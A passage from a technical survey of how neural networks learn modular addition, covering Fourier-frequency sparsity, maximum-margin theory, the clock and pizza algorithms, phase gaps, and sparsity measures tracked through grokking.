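The exponent 3 in the norm matters for this result because doubling all the weights of a neuron multiplies both its output and the cube of its length by eight. A frequency therefore incurs the same penalty whether it is represented by one large neuron or many small ones. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the squared length, which grows only by a factor of four, so it favors a few large neurons, and the theorem doesn't cover it. He et al. object to the analysis partly because this regularization is nonstandard. In ReLU networks, doubling the weights multiplies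 the output by four, so ordinary weight decay is the matching penalty, but the evidence for those networks is experimental.

That evidence is fairly good. Morwani and colleagues trained networks of 500 neurons on the full addition table for p = 71. With squared activation and the L₂,₃ penalty, each neuron's strongest frequency held virtually all of its power. With ReLU and weight decay, it held around 90%. In both cases the neurons were spread nearly evenly over the frequencies.

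*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to sums of more than two numbers, with the activation's power equal to the number of inputs. Reaching the largest margin again requires all frequencies. The width sufficient for the proof grows from 4(p−1) neurons for two inputs to 64(p−1) for four.

Both theorems concern the best possible solution on the complete table. Another theorem links them to training by showing that the lowest point of the regularized loss approaches the maximum margin as the penalty goes to zero. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find that point, and a network trained on only part of the table has a different loss.

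### Full coverage with shared weights

He and colleagues worked out the logits when the network adds its two one-hot vectors, so that a and b share their weights and phases. They assume that every frequency has the same number of neurons, that all neurons are equally strong, and that the phases within each frequency are balanced around the circle. Most of the unwanted waves then cancel exactly, but the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c line up, because their leftover phase φ₁ − φ₂ is zero. According to their Proposition 4.2, the result is

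$$\text{logit}(c)=S\left(-1+\frac p2\,\mathbf 1\{c=a+b\}+\frac p4\,\mathbf 1\{c=2a\}+\frac p4\,\mathbf 1\{c=2b\}\right)$$

where all equalities are mod p, each indicator **1** is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and S grows with the number and strength of the neurons. With p = 23 and the inputs 5 and 4, the right answer 9 gets 10.5 S. The answers 10 and 8, which are twice the inputs, get 4.75 S each, and the remaining 20 answers get −S. Measured from that floor, the false peaks are half as high as the true one.

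The false peaks cut the margin in half but never change the answer. When a = b, all three peaks fall on the same answer and the margin is even larger.

He and colleagues then tested what happens with fewer frequencies. They built networks of 128 neurons with a fixed strength per neuron and divided the neurons among different numbers of frequencies. For each number of frequencies, they averaged the loss over the possible choices.

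| Frequencies used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.0288 |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The last value is close to what the proposition predicts. With 128 neurons of this strength, the output for the right answer exceeds the false peaks by a little over 32 for any large modulus, and e⁻³² is about 10⁻¹⁴.

They conclude that full coverage makes the best use of a fixed number of neurons. The table supports that, but the loss measures confidence as well as correctness. With balanced phases and a prime p, a single frequency ranks the right answer first for every pair. Its loss of 1.64 reflects the right answer's small lead, which larger weights would increase. The loss is already small with four frequencies, and using all of them reduces it further.

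In a second test, He and colleagues kept all the frequencies and restricted the phases to part of the circle. With phases between 0 and 0.4π, the loss was 4.82, far worse than with one frequency and balanced phases. With phases up to 0.8π, it was 0.002. These networks have the same power spectrum as the one with a loss of 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the sparsity measures are the same for all of them.

### Why a few frequencies can be enough

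Full coverage is the best solution by these standards, yet the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed has only five key frequencies out of 56. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* offers a reason, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, why so few can be enough. The theorem lets one do arithmetic mod 91 by working mod 7 and mod 13 separately. If the answer mod 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A wave of frequency 13 has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder mod 7, and a wave of frequency 7 has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder mod 13, so two frequencies are enough to identify the answer.

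A prime modulus has no such factors. A wave can still narrow the answer to candidates near its crests, and a wave of another frequency narrows it to a different group. If each frequency removes a fixed proportion of the remaining candidates, the number of frequencies needed grows like the logarithm of p.

To make this precise, the paper considers m frequencies chosen at random, all equally strong. The right answer scores m, the sum of m crests. The lead over every wrong answer is more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, if

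$$m>\frac{2\ln p-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

Setting δ to about 0.156 and ρ to one half reduces the condition to m > ln p. For p = 113, ln p is 4.7, so five frequencies would be enough, which is how many the transformer uses. The close match is partly luck, because other choices of δ and ρ give other numbers. The proof is also heuristic, because it replaces each cosine with a parabola near its peak, which slightly overstates the lead. The logarithmic growth is more believable than any particular number of frequencies.

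The two results are compatible, as a calculation for p = 113 shows. Suppose the waves have equal strengths that add up to 1, with no false peaks. The lead of the right answer over the best wrong one is then:

| Frequencies used (p = 113) | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 0.48 |
| All 56 | 1.01 |

The middle row has the transformer's five key frequencies. Going from one frequency to these five multiplies the lead by about 300, and adding the other 51 only doubles it. Some other benefit of using few frequencies could easily outweigh the loss of that last factor of two.

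Training results agree with this for some architectures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that the number of frequencies in trained transformers and MLPs closely follows a logarithmic curve, for prime and composite moduli from single digits to several thousand. Single-frequency solutions also exist, but they appeared only at the edge of the range of training settings, which the paper attributes to their poor margins.

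MLPs with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs are the exception. For moduli from 59 to 66, they learned all the frequencies, as the maximum-margin theorem predicts. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer greatly reduced the number. This supports the suspicion that the embedding, and not only attention, accounts for the difference Mehendale and Chopra found between their MLP and their transformer.

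The paper leaves open why an extra layer has this effect. Its theorem shows that a few frequencies are enough for a good margin, but the paper agrees with Morwani and colleagues that using all of them would be better. The reason may be weight decay, which tends to reduce the number of directions in use when it is applied to several matrices in a row. Each frequency takes up two directions in the embedding, one for the sine and one for the cosine, so this could reduce the number of frequencies. The maximum-margin theorem doesn't include an embedding, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

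### What this means for a key-frequency count

A network that adds correctly mod 113 can have any number of key frequencies from one to 56. Theory narrows the range only with further assumptions. If the network has one hidden layer, one-hot inputs and a suitable penalty, the expected number is 56. With a trainable embedding, it is probably around five. The count therefore has no universal value in the generalizing phase, and a difference in count between two networks doesn't show that one has learned the task better.

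With a 5% threshold, the frequency count for the maximum-margin network's layer would be zero, because all 56 frequencies have about equal power.

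## The clock and the pizza algorithms and their Fourier spectra

The clock and pizza algorithms produce different logits, but their weights can have the same power spectrum, because changing only the phases of a network with Gromov's weights can turn one kind of logits into the other.

### The clock

Nanda and colleagues described the clock first, under the name Fourier multiplication. For one frequency k, with ω = 2πk/p, it has three steps:

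1. The embedding turns a into the point (cos ωa, sin ωa) and b into the point (cos ωb, sin ωb).
2. The network multiplies coordinates of the two points to get the point at the angle ω(a + b). Its first coordinate is cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb, and its second is sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb.
3. For each candidate answer c, the final matrix takes the dot product of this point with (cos ωc, sin ωc).

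The result is

$$\text{logit}_{\text{clock}}(c)=\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

and the final matrix adds up these waves over all key frequencies. Attention can supply the products in step 2, because it multiplies a symbol's vector by a proportion that itself depends on the symbols. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, attention and the ReLU neurons do this step together.

For p = 7 and k = 1, the inputs 5 and 4 have the points (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43). The two formulas in step 2 give (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2, the correct value of 5 + 4 mod 7.

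### The pizza

The pizza algorithm of Zhong and colleagues has the same first step. It then avoids multiplying the inputs:

1. The embedding places a and b on the circle.
2. The network averages the two points. Their midpoint lies in the direction ω(a + b)/2 or exactly opposite, at a distance of |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| from the center.
3. The neurons double the angle of the midpoint and keep its distance.
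4. The final matrix takes the dot product with (cos ωc, sin ωc).

The logits are those of the clock times the distance:

$$\text{logit}_{\text{pizza}}(c)=\left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

For 5 and 4, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70), at an angle of 231° and a distance of 0.90. Doubling the angle gives 463°, or 103° after subtracting a full turn, which is again the angle of 2. Doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the center. The midpoint for 1 and 1 is at 51°, for example, and 51° and 231° both double to 103°.

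All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center. The region nearest to the line for a given answer consists of two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name. The four pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7 show how the distance affects the answer:

| Pair (p = 7, k = 1) | Distance of midpoint | Lead of right answer, clock | Lead of right answer, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
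| 5 and 4 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 6 and 3 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

Both algorithms rank 2 first every time, but the pizza does so with little confidence for 6 and 3.

Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas on a transformer with constant attention and p = 59. They removed all but one circle from its embedding and compared the resulting logits with each formula. For each of three circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%. As the clock formula predicts, the right answer's logit in a transformer with ordinary attention did not depend on a − b. Once they isolated a circle, however, that logit varied with a + b, which the formula does not predict. They suspect that an imperfect final step causes this variation.

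### Nearly opposite points

The midpoint of two opposite points is the center, which has no direction. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 therefore have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. When p is odd, no two residues are exactly opposite, but the midpoint's distance from the center can still fall to sin(π/2p), which is 0.22 for p = 7 and 0.027 for p = 59. The ranking of candidate answers remains correct in exact arithmetic, but a small error elsewhere in the network can change it.

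A network that adds the two embeddings before its first nonlinearity can't avoid this problem on a single circle. Zhong and colleagues proved that any weighted sum of cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb that treats a and b alike contains the factor cos(ω(a − b)/2). This factor is zero when a and b are at opposite points on the circle, so every neuron receives zero from that circle and later layers get no information from it.

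Other circles can help because points opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The constant-attention network's main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44 (the same as 15), and are weakest when a and b differ by 26, 10 and 2, respectively. If the circles have equal strength, their three distances add up to at least 0.90 for every pair, out of a maximum of 3.

The network's accuracy was 32.8% with only the strongest circle and 91.4% with three circles. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles.

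### Accompanying circles

The embedding of the constant-attention network also contains three weaker circles, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. Each one belongs to a main circle and has twice its frequency. Two residues that are nearly opposite on the main circle are neighbors on the accompanying one, because doubling an angle of nearly 180° gives nearly a full turn. The network uses the midpoint on this second circle directly, with a minus sign and without doubling its angle again:

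$$\text{logit}_{\text{acc}}(c)=-\cos\big(\omega(a-b)\big)\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here ω still belongs to the main circle. For nearly opposite points, the first factor, including its minus sign, is close to 1, so the accompanying circle raises the right answer's score where the main circle is weak. For a = b the factor is −1 and the accompanying circle lowers that score, so it works only as a supplement to the main circle.

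The paper describes the accompanying circle in two ways that are consistent, though they seem to conflict. According to the appendix, its frequency is twice as large. According to the main text, the difference between adjacent numbers is half as large. Adjacent numbers are those next to each other on the circle, and their difference is the inverse of the frequency modulo p, so doubling the frequency halves the difference modulo p. For example, with p = 59 and frequency 17, the neighbor of 0 is 7, since 17 × 7 = 119, which leaves a remainder of 1. At frequency 34, the neighbor of 0 is 33, since 34 × 33 = 1,122 also leaves a remainder of 1. Modulo 59, 33 is half of 7, because 2 × 33 = 66, which leaves a remainder of 7. A table in the paper lists both circles of a pair under the same frequency, which can be confusing, but that is the frequency of their output.

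| Main circle | Accompanying circle | Output frequency of both | Main circle weakest at a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 25 (same as 34) | 17 | ±26 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | ±10 |
| 15 (same as 44) | 29 (same as 88) | 15 | ±2 |

A count of frequencies in this embedding can therefore reach six, although Zhong and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.7% with the three main circles alone. The accompanying circles alone give 16.7%, and both sets together give 100%. The 99.7% is higher than the 91.4% above, perhaps because the lower figure comes from discarding every other direction of the embedding too. The spectrum of the output matrix would give a count of three.

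The accompanying circles matter more early in training. In a constant-attention network after 600 passes through the data, removing one of them lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network first forms these circles to repair the main ones, and that weight decay later prunes them.

### How ReLU neurons double an angle

Nanda and colleagues described what enters and leaves the hidden layer but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues gave a small construction for the pizza, based on the approximation

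$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$$

which is never off by more than 0.17. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| is roughly the first coordinate of the point with the doubled angle. The same formula applied to axes turned by 45° gives the second coordinate. Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so eight neurons are enough for one circle.

For inputs 5 and 4 with p = 7, this construction gives (−0.14, 0.79) instead of the exact (−0.20, 0.88). The angle is 100° instead of 103°, but neighboring answers are 51° apart, so the error doesn't change the answer.

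Trained networks use more neurons. In one with two hidden layers, Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons working on a single circle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found the pattern behind such groups in transformers with constant attention. (They number the attention rates the other way round, so their rate of 1 means constant attention.) Each neuron has an input phase φ and an output phase very close to 2φ, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The sum over neurons is then an approximation to an integral:

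$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(\omega c+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\frac23\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under this curve. The factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| is the same for all neurons with the same frequency, so it stays outside the integral.

In their main example, with p = 59 and key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, the error of this approximation was 3 to 5%. They also derived an upper bound on the error without running the network on every input, but it was much looser, at 48 to 70%. Of 151 networks with different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. For 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks, all measured errors were below 10%.

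### The phase gap

The neurons that Yip and colleagues describe respond to a and b with the same phase, whereas Gromov's weights allow the two phases to differ. A short calculation, which is not in Gromov's paper, gives the effect of this difference on the logits.

For a neuron with input phases φ₁ and φ₂, let S = φ₁ + φ₂ be the output phase and δ = φ₁ − φ₂ the phase gap. Assume a squared activation and many neurons of the same frequency, with S uniform around the circle and δ independent of S and as often positive as negative. Six of the nine waves in each neuron's contribution then average to zero across the neurons, because their leftover phases contain S. The useful wave remains, along with the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c, whose leftover phases are δ and −δ.

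Let r be the average of cos δ over the neurons. The average of sin δ is zero by symmetry, so the average contribution per neuron is

$$\tfrac12\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)+\tfrac r4\Big[\cos\big(\omega(2a-c)\big)+\cos\big(\omega(2b-c)\big)\Big]$$

The two cosines in the bracket add up to 2 cos(ω(a + b − c)) cos(ω(a − b)). Therefore

$$\text{logit}(c)\;\propto\;\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)\,\Big[1+r\cos\big(\omega(a-b)\big)\Big]$$

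If every phase gap is zero, r = 1 and the bracket equals 2cos²(ω(a − b)/2). This is the pizza algorithm, except that the distance-dependent factor is squared because the activation squares its input. He et al. found the same squared factor for a neuron with shared input weights. If the two phases are independent, r = 0 and the logits are those of the clock. Values of r between 0 and 1 give a continuous range of networks between the clock and the pizza.

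Each neuron's weights are three cosine waves of height 1, whatever its phases are, so their amplitudes do not depend on r. The key-frequency count, the IPR and the Gini coefficient are the same for r = 0 and r = 1, both for each neuron and for the whole layer.

The result for r = 1 depends on the nonlinearity, but independent uniform phases give clock-like logits with any nonlinearity. The angles ωa + φ₁ and ωb + φ₂ are then uniform and independent for every a and b, so the average can depend only on how the output angle relates to them, and therefore only on a + b − c. For ReLU, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* computes this average as 4/(3π²) times cos(ω(a + b − c)), with no a − b factor. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* also uses independent phases in its proof that idealized ReLU networks reach perfect accuracy at infinite width, even with square-wave weights.

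However, a network can produce clock-like logits without using the clock's mechanism. A network with r = 0 never multiplies two embeddings in an attention step, and it need not represent the point at angle ω(a + b) before the neurons act.

If the gaps cluster around some angle rather than being symmetric, the pizza is shifted, and its logits are strongest at a particular nonzero difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues saw this in a network with separate embeddings for the two inputs, whose circles were slightly misaligned. One of its pizzas was displaced by 10 positions out of 59. Separate weights for the inputs therefore don't remove the a − b factor unless the gap also varies between neurons.

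Trained transformers seem close enough to Gromov's form for the calculation to be relevant. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that, once the residues are put in their order on the circle, neurons from a pizza network look identical to sums of one wave in a and one in b.

### The two-input spectrum of the logits

The a − b factor appears in a Fourier spectrum of the logits if the transform runs over a and b together. Each wave then has two frequencies, one for each input. A wave that depends only on a + b has the same frequency for both.

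For a fixed c, the useful wave has frequencies (k, k) and height 1. The other two have frequencies (2k, 0) and (0, 2k) and height r/2. Power goes with the square of the height, so the share that depends on the sum alone is

$$\frac{1}{1+2\,(r/2)^2}=\frac{1}{1+r^2/2}$$

| Phase gaps | r | Factor at a = b | Factor at opposite points | Sum-only share | IPR of each weight list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
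| All zero | 1 | 2 | 0 | 67% | 1 |
| Spread evenly within ±45° | 0.90 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 71% | 1 |
| Spread evenly within ±90° | 0.64 | 1.64 | 0.36 | 83% | 1 |
| Spread evenly over the whole circle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The share of 2/3 for r = 1 agrees with He and colleagues' finding that the false peaks at 2a and 2b are half as high as the true one, because two waves of half the height together have half the power of the useful wave. For other values of r, the false peaks are r/2 times as high as the true one. The largest-margin network of Morwani and colleagues must have r = 0 at every frequency, since all its wrong answers tie.

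For the original pizza with its absolute value, the share is the squared average of |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| divided by the average of its square. These are (2/π)² and ½, which gives 8/π², or about 81%. The output depends less strongly on a − b with the absolute value than with the square, because the absolute value suppresses fewer pairs. A clock formula would also explain about 81% of the variation in perfect pizza logits. Zhong and colleagues measured 75%, which is not far from this given that their network doubles angles only approximately and that they scaled the logits differently.

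### Clock-like logits with equal phases

Yip and colleagues got a puzzling result when they fitted both formulas to the complete logits of their main network. The network had constant attention and equal phases, so it should have used the pizza algorithm, but the clock formula explained 98% of the variation and the pizza formula 86%.

Their explanation is a weak second wave in the neurons' inputs. In about 84% of the neurons across their networks, the second-strongest frequency was twice the main one, and its phase was usually close to twice the main phase plus half a turn. Such a wave adds a term proportional to −cos(ω(a − b)) cos(ω(a + b − c)) to the logits, which is exactly the output of an accompanying circle and counteracts the a − b factor of the main wave.

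Yip and colleagues derive the term as if the second wave passed through the ReLU alone, but a real neuron first adds it to the main wave. This makes no difference when the second wave is weak. To a first approximation, the whole term comes from the linear half of the ReLU, x/2. This fits their finding that, when they kept only the absolute-value half, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the clock formula 85%.

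A second wave with only 16/(9π²), or 18%, of the main wave's height removes the largest a − b term from the pizza's logits. The sum-only share then rises from 81% to 99%, close to the 98% that Yip and colleagues measured. The main frequency would still hold 97% of the power in the neuron's input, and in their network it held more than 96% for most neurons. The second wave would lower the IPR of the neuron's input weights from 1 to 0.94, so this route to clock-like logits makes the weights slightly less sparse.

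In Zhong and colleagues' network, by contrast, the accompanying circles had almost no influence by the end of training. The difference may come from weight decay, which Zhong and colleagues set to 2 and Yip and colleagues set to 0.01. This would fit the conjecture that weight decay prunes these circles.

### Measuring the difference

One way to separate clock-like from pizza-like networks is to measure r directly from the neurons' phases, but chance limits the precision of this measurement. With 30 neurons per frequency and independent random phases, r typically differs from zero by about 0.13.

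The inputs to the neurons give another estimate of r. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that when all phase gaps are zero, the inputs to all neurons of one frequency depend on only two numbers, the coordinates of the pizza algorithm's midpoint. With independent phases, they depend on four, the coordinates of both points, and the possible inputs form a torus instead of a disc. Under the assumptions of the phase-gap calculation, the midpoint's two coordinates account for (1 + r)/2 of the variance. In a trained network with concatenated embeddings, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found four directions that each accounted for about 25% of the variance, which corresponds to r near 0. In a network that added the embeddings, two directions together accounted for more than 99%, so r was above 0.98.

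They also record the pair (a, b) that activates each neuron most. When the neuron's two phases are equal, this pair lies on or near the diagonal a = b, so its distance from the diagonal indicates the size of the phase gap. They use such measurements as part of their argument that the clock does not occur in practice, a disputed claim.

The sum-only share of the logits can be computed without access to the weights, and it can distinguish both algorithms from noise. For p = 59, random logits would have a share of about 1/60, compared with 67 to 81% for a pizza and 100% for a clock. But a lookup table that contains every sum also has a share of 100%, since its logits depend only on whether c equals a + b.

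A phase measure and the sum-only share can also classify the same network differently. In the main example of Yip and colleagues, the phases of the main waves match the pizza algorithm, but the logits are almost those of the clock algorithm.

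## Sparsity followed through training

The spectra described so far come from networks before or after training. To work as an order parameter for grokking, a sparsity measure also has to change when test accuracy rises. Several studies measured sparsity during training, and in most of them it increased gradually, starting long before the network generalized and continuing afterwards.

### Three phases in a transformer

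In 2023, Nanda and colleagues published the first detailed curves of sparsity during training. They trained their transformer on 30% of the addition table for p = 113, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set). They used AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, with a weight decay of 1. During training, they computed the Gini coefficient for the embedding and for the combined matrix that turns the hidden neurons' outputs into logits.

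They also devised two measures that test whether the network uses its key frequencies. Both start by writing the logits for all pairs as waves in a and b. Restricted loss is the loss computed from only the constant part and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after the key frequencies are removed. A memorized table spreads its power over all frequencies, so removing five of them barely changes its loss. Excluded loss therefore rises when the network switches from relying on memorization to relying on the waves.

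The curves divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high | nearly flat |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | still high | rises slowly |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly | rises sharply |

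The network already had a working set of waves before test loss dropped, but the memorized part still interfered with them on new pairs. Weight decay removed that part during cleanup. The Gini coefficient rose sharply then because it depends on how little power the other frequencies have as well as how much the key frequencies have. It is therefore a good marker of the jump in accuracy but a poor marker of when the network starts to learn addition.

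Restricted and excluded loss detect that earlier change, but computing them requires knowing the final key frequencies. To avoid this, Nanda and colleagues suggest computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and taking the largest value. Another limitation is that restricted loss keeps only waves in a + b, so it would remove the a − b factor from a pizza network's logits and score the network as if it were a clock.

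Four more runs with other random seeds gave Gini curves of the same shape. All of them finished memorizing around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. The networks ended up with three or four key frequencies instead of five.

Some networks trained with dropout were the one exception to the link between generalizing and a sparse embedding. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, helped these networks generalize, but their embeddings and output matrices were not sparse in the Fourier basis. A low Gini coefficient for the embedding therefore doesn't prove that a network has failed to generalize.

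### One frequency at a time

575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public release of two complete training runs, tracks each frequency separately, so it can show whether the key frequencies grow together or one after another, which a single Gini curve can't. Its larger run has a similar setup to the one above. It trains a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table for p = 113, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. Training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136, and test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017, which is the transition in the table below.

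For each frequency, the release gives its share of the embedding's power and a measure called purity. Purity is the share of the signal that oscillates at that frequency, measured in the plane where the frequency is strongest. The baseline is about 50%, and a clean circle is close to 100%.

| Frequency | Share at epoch 1,000 | Share at the transition | Final share | Purity above 90% from epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
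| 34 | 4.7% | 14.4% | 20.2% | 4,100 |
| 21 | 2.8% | 16.8% | 27.2% | 8,400 |
| 44 | 2.2% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 9,600 |
| 26 | 2.4% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 10,300 |
| All four | 12.1% | 54.0% | 91.8% | |

An even spread would give each frequency 1.8%. Frequency 34 led in the embedding at epoch 1,000 and formed a clean circle less than halfway to the transition, but two other frequencies had overtaken it by the end of training.

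These shares are enough to estimate what the usual measures would have read, if the rest of the power was spread evenly over the other 52 frequencies:

| Measure | Epoch 1,000 | Transition | End | Part of the change complete at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the four frequencies | 12% | 54% | 92% | 53% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 53% |
| IPR | 0.019 | 0.081 | 0.218 | 31% |
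| Participation ratio | 53 | 12 | 4.6 | 84% |

An uneven remainder would raise the Gini coefficient somewhat and barely affect the other rows. Someone plotting the participation ratio would conclude that most of the change came before generalization, while someone plotting its reciprocal, the IPR, would conclude that most of it came after. Whether sparsity seems to "lead" or "lag" grokking therefore depends partly on which of the two is plotted.

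Between epoch 1,000 and the transition, the combined share of the four frequencies grew by about 4.6 percentage points per 1,000 epochs. From the transition to epoch 15,000 it grew by about 7.6 points per 1,000 epochs, then stopped changing. The average growth rate rose by a factor of only 1.6, while test accuracy went from near chance to almost perfect.

Some frequencies also gained power during training and then lost it. Frequency 6 reached 2.8% of the power by epoch 9,000 but had fallen to 0.1% by epoch 15,000. Frequency 25 was briefly a fifth active frequency, with 7% of the power at epoch 12,000, before it also faded. Counting key frequencies with a 5% threshold would have given five at epoch 12,000 and four at the end of training.

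Training again with the same seed can change the number of key frequencies. An earlier run by 575-lab with the same settings, seed and training pairs ended with five frequencies, the four above and frequency 6. Its final test accuracy was 99.84% instead of 100%. The reported explanation is that graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, which causes tiny rounding differences, and that 40,000 training steps amplified these into a different solution. One rerun is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a difference of one key frequency between two networks may mean nothing.

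### Networks with concatenated inputs

Gromov followed the mean IPR of the hidden neurons in the two-layer network with a square nonlinearity, using AdamW. The curve has four parts:

1. The mean IPR rises slowly and in a straight line from the start of training.
2. The growth speeds up, at about the time that test accuracy rises.
3. After test accuracy has reached 100%, the IPR keeps rising in a straight line, now much faster.
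4. It levels off once the weights are periodic.

The curve is therefore steepest after accuracy has already reached its maximum. This makes it hard to infer generalization from the IPR, because two networks with perfect test accuracy can have quite different IPRs if one has trained for longer.

The curve also levels off below the value for Gromov's hand-built weights. Gromov attributes the gap to noise that remains in the trained weights, and finds that more data and longer training reduce it. Evidently, a network can get every answer right even if its weights aren't perfectly clean waves.

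Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, used a similar network, with p = 29 and 512 neurons, trained on 70% of the addition table. Lin's measure instead uses the empirical neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by how similarly the network's outputs for them respond to small changes in the weights. The measure checks whether the kernel's strongest patterns over the table match waves in a + b. For p = 29 there are 14 frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, so a perfect match scores 28.

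The score started small and rose smoothly until about epoch 100, when the transition ended. It rose fastest near epoch 75, when the transition began. Its final value was 26.5, compared with 1.8 for random directions. The score follows test accuracy more closely than Gromov's IPR does. One reason may be that the network needs waves in a + b to produce the answer, while the IPR describes the input weights that come before them.

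The choice of waves matters because a high match with waves in a and b separately would not be evidence of grokking. Lin also found that the kernel's strongest patterns already matched these waves before any training, which follows from how the kernel is built.

Lin repeated the experiment on a transformer with the same p, trained on half the table with a weight decay of 1. The match with waves in a + b again grew fastest near the start of grokking, at around epoch 200. This transformer had two key frequencies, 1 and 12, whereas the network without attention had learned all 14.

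### Competition inside a neuron

He et al. give the most detailed account of how a single neuron comes to have one frequency. Their theory covers a network with summed inputs, a square nonlinearity and very small starting weights, trained on the full addition table.

At the start of training, each neuron's random weights contain every frequency. For one frequency, let α be the amplitude of its wave in the input weights and β the amplitude in the output weights. Let D be the misalignment, twice the input phase minus the output phase, which should be zero in a finished network. As long as all weights are small, these three numbers change as follows:

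$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}\approx -p\left(4\beta-\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

No other frequency or neuron appears in the equations, so each frequency evolves at its own rate without suppressing the others. An aligned wave has cos D near 1 and grows at a rate that increases with its amplitude. A badly aligned wave first shrinks or stalls while its phases move towards alignment.

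Small initial differences between frequencies grow very quickly. When two frequencies are both perfectly aligned, with α = √2β, the equations for each reduce to dβ/dt = 2pβ². If one starts 10% stronger, then by the time it has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown only tenfold. The stronger frequency then has 11 times the amplitude and 121 times the power of the other, and the neuron's IPR is close to 1.

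He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins. They proved that if all frequencies start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. Different neurons start with different phases and so end up with different frequencies, which lets the layer as a whole cover all of them.

With ReLU the separation is only approximate. When each neuron started with a single frequency, weak waves appeared in its input weights at three and five times that frequency, and in its output weights at two and three times. The odd multiples in the input weights are consistent with the nearly square input waves that other ReLU networks learn. The paper's proposition about this leakage places the odd multiples in the output weights instead, which contradicts the paper's experiment, so the two layers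 were probably switched by mistake.

### Pruning by weight decay

The race explains training on the complete table. To study grokking, He et al. trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons on 75% of the table for p = 23, using AdamW with a strong weight decay of 2. They averaged the IPR over the neurons' input and output weights.

The IPR rose substantially while the network was still memorizing. By step 2,200, when this stage ended, most neurons had a visible main frequency with weaker, irregular waves around it, and the phases were roughly aligned. The memorizing network therefore had a distorted version of the final solution rather than a lookup table with a flat spectrum.

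In the next stage, each neuron's main frequency component kept growing, while weight decay shrank the others. Test loss dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss was so small that weight decay was almost the only thing still changing the weights. The weights began to shrink overall, and the remaining test errors slowly disappeared.

The IPR rises early, whereas the transformer's Gini coefficient stays nearly flat during memorization. Part of the difference comes from the measures, since a Gini coefficient for the whole layer would not have shown most of the change inside single neurons. The training data probably matter too, because when the training set covers three quarters of a small table, even a solution that fits only the training pairs has to be fairly close to addition.

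He et al. treat the sine and cosine parts of each wave separately, so their sparsity measure averages about ¾ for a layer of perfect waves and starts at about 0.12 for random weights.

### Which frequencies come first?

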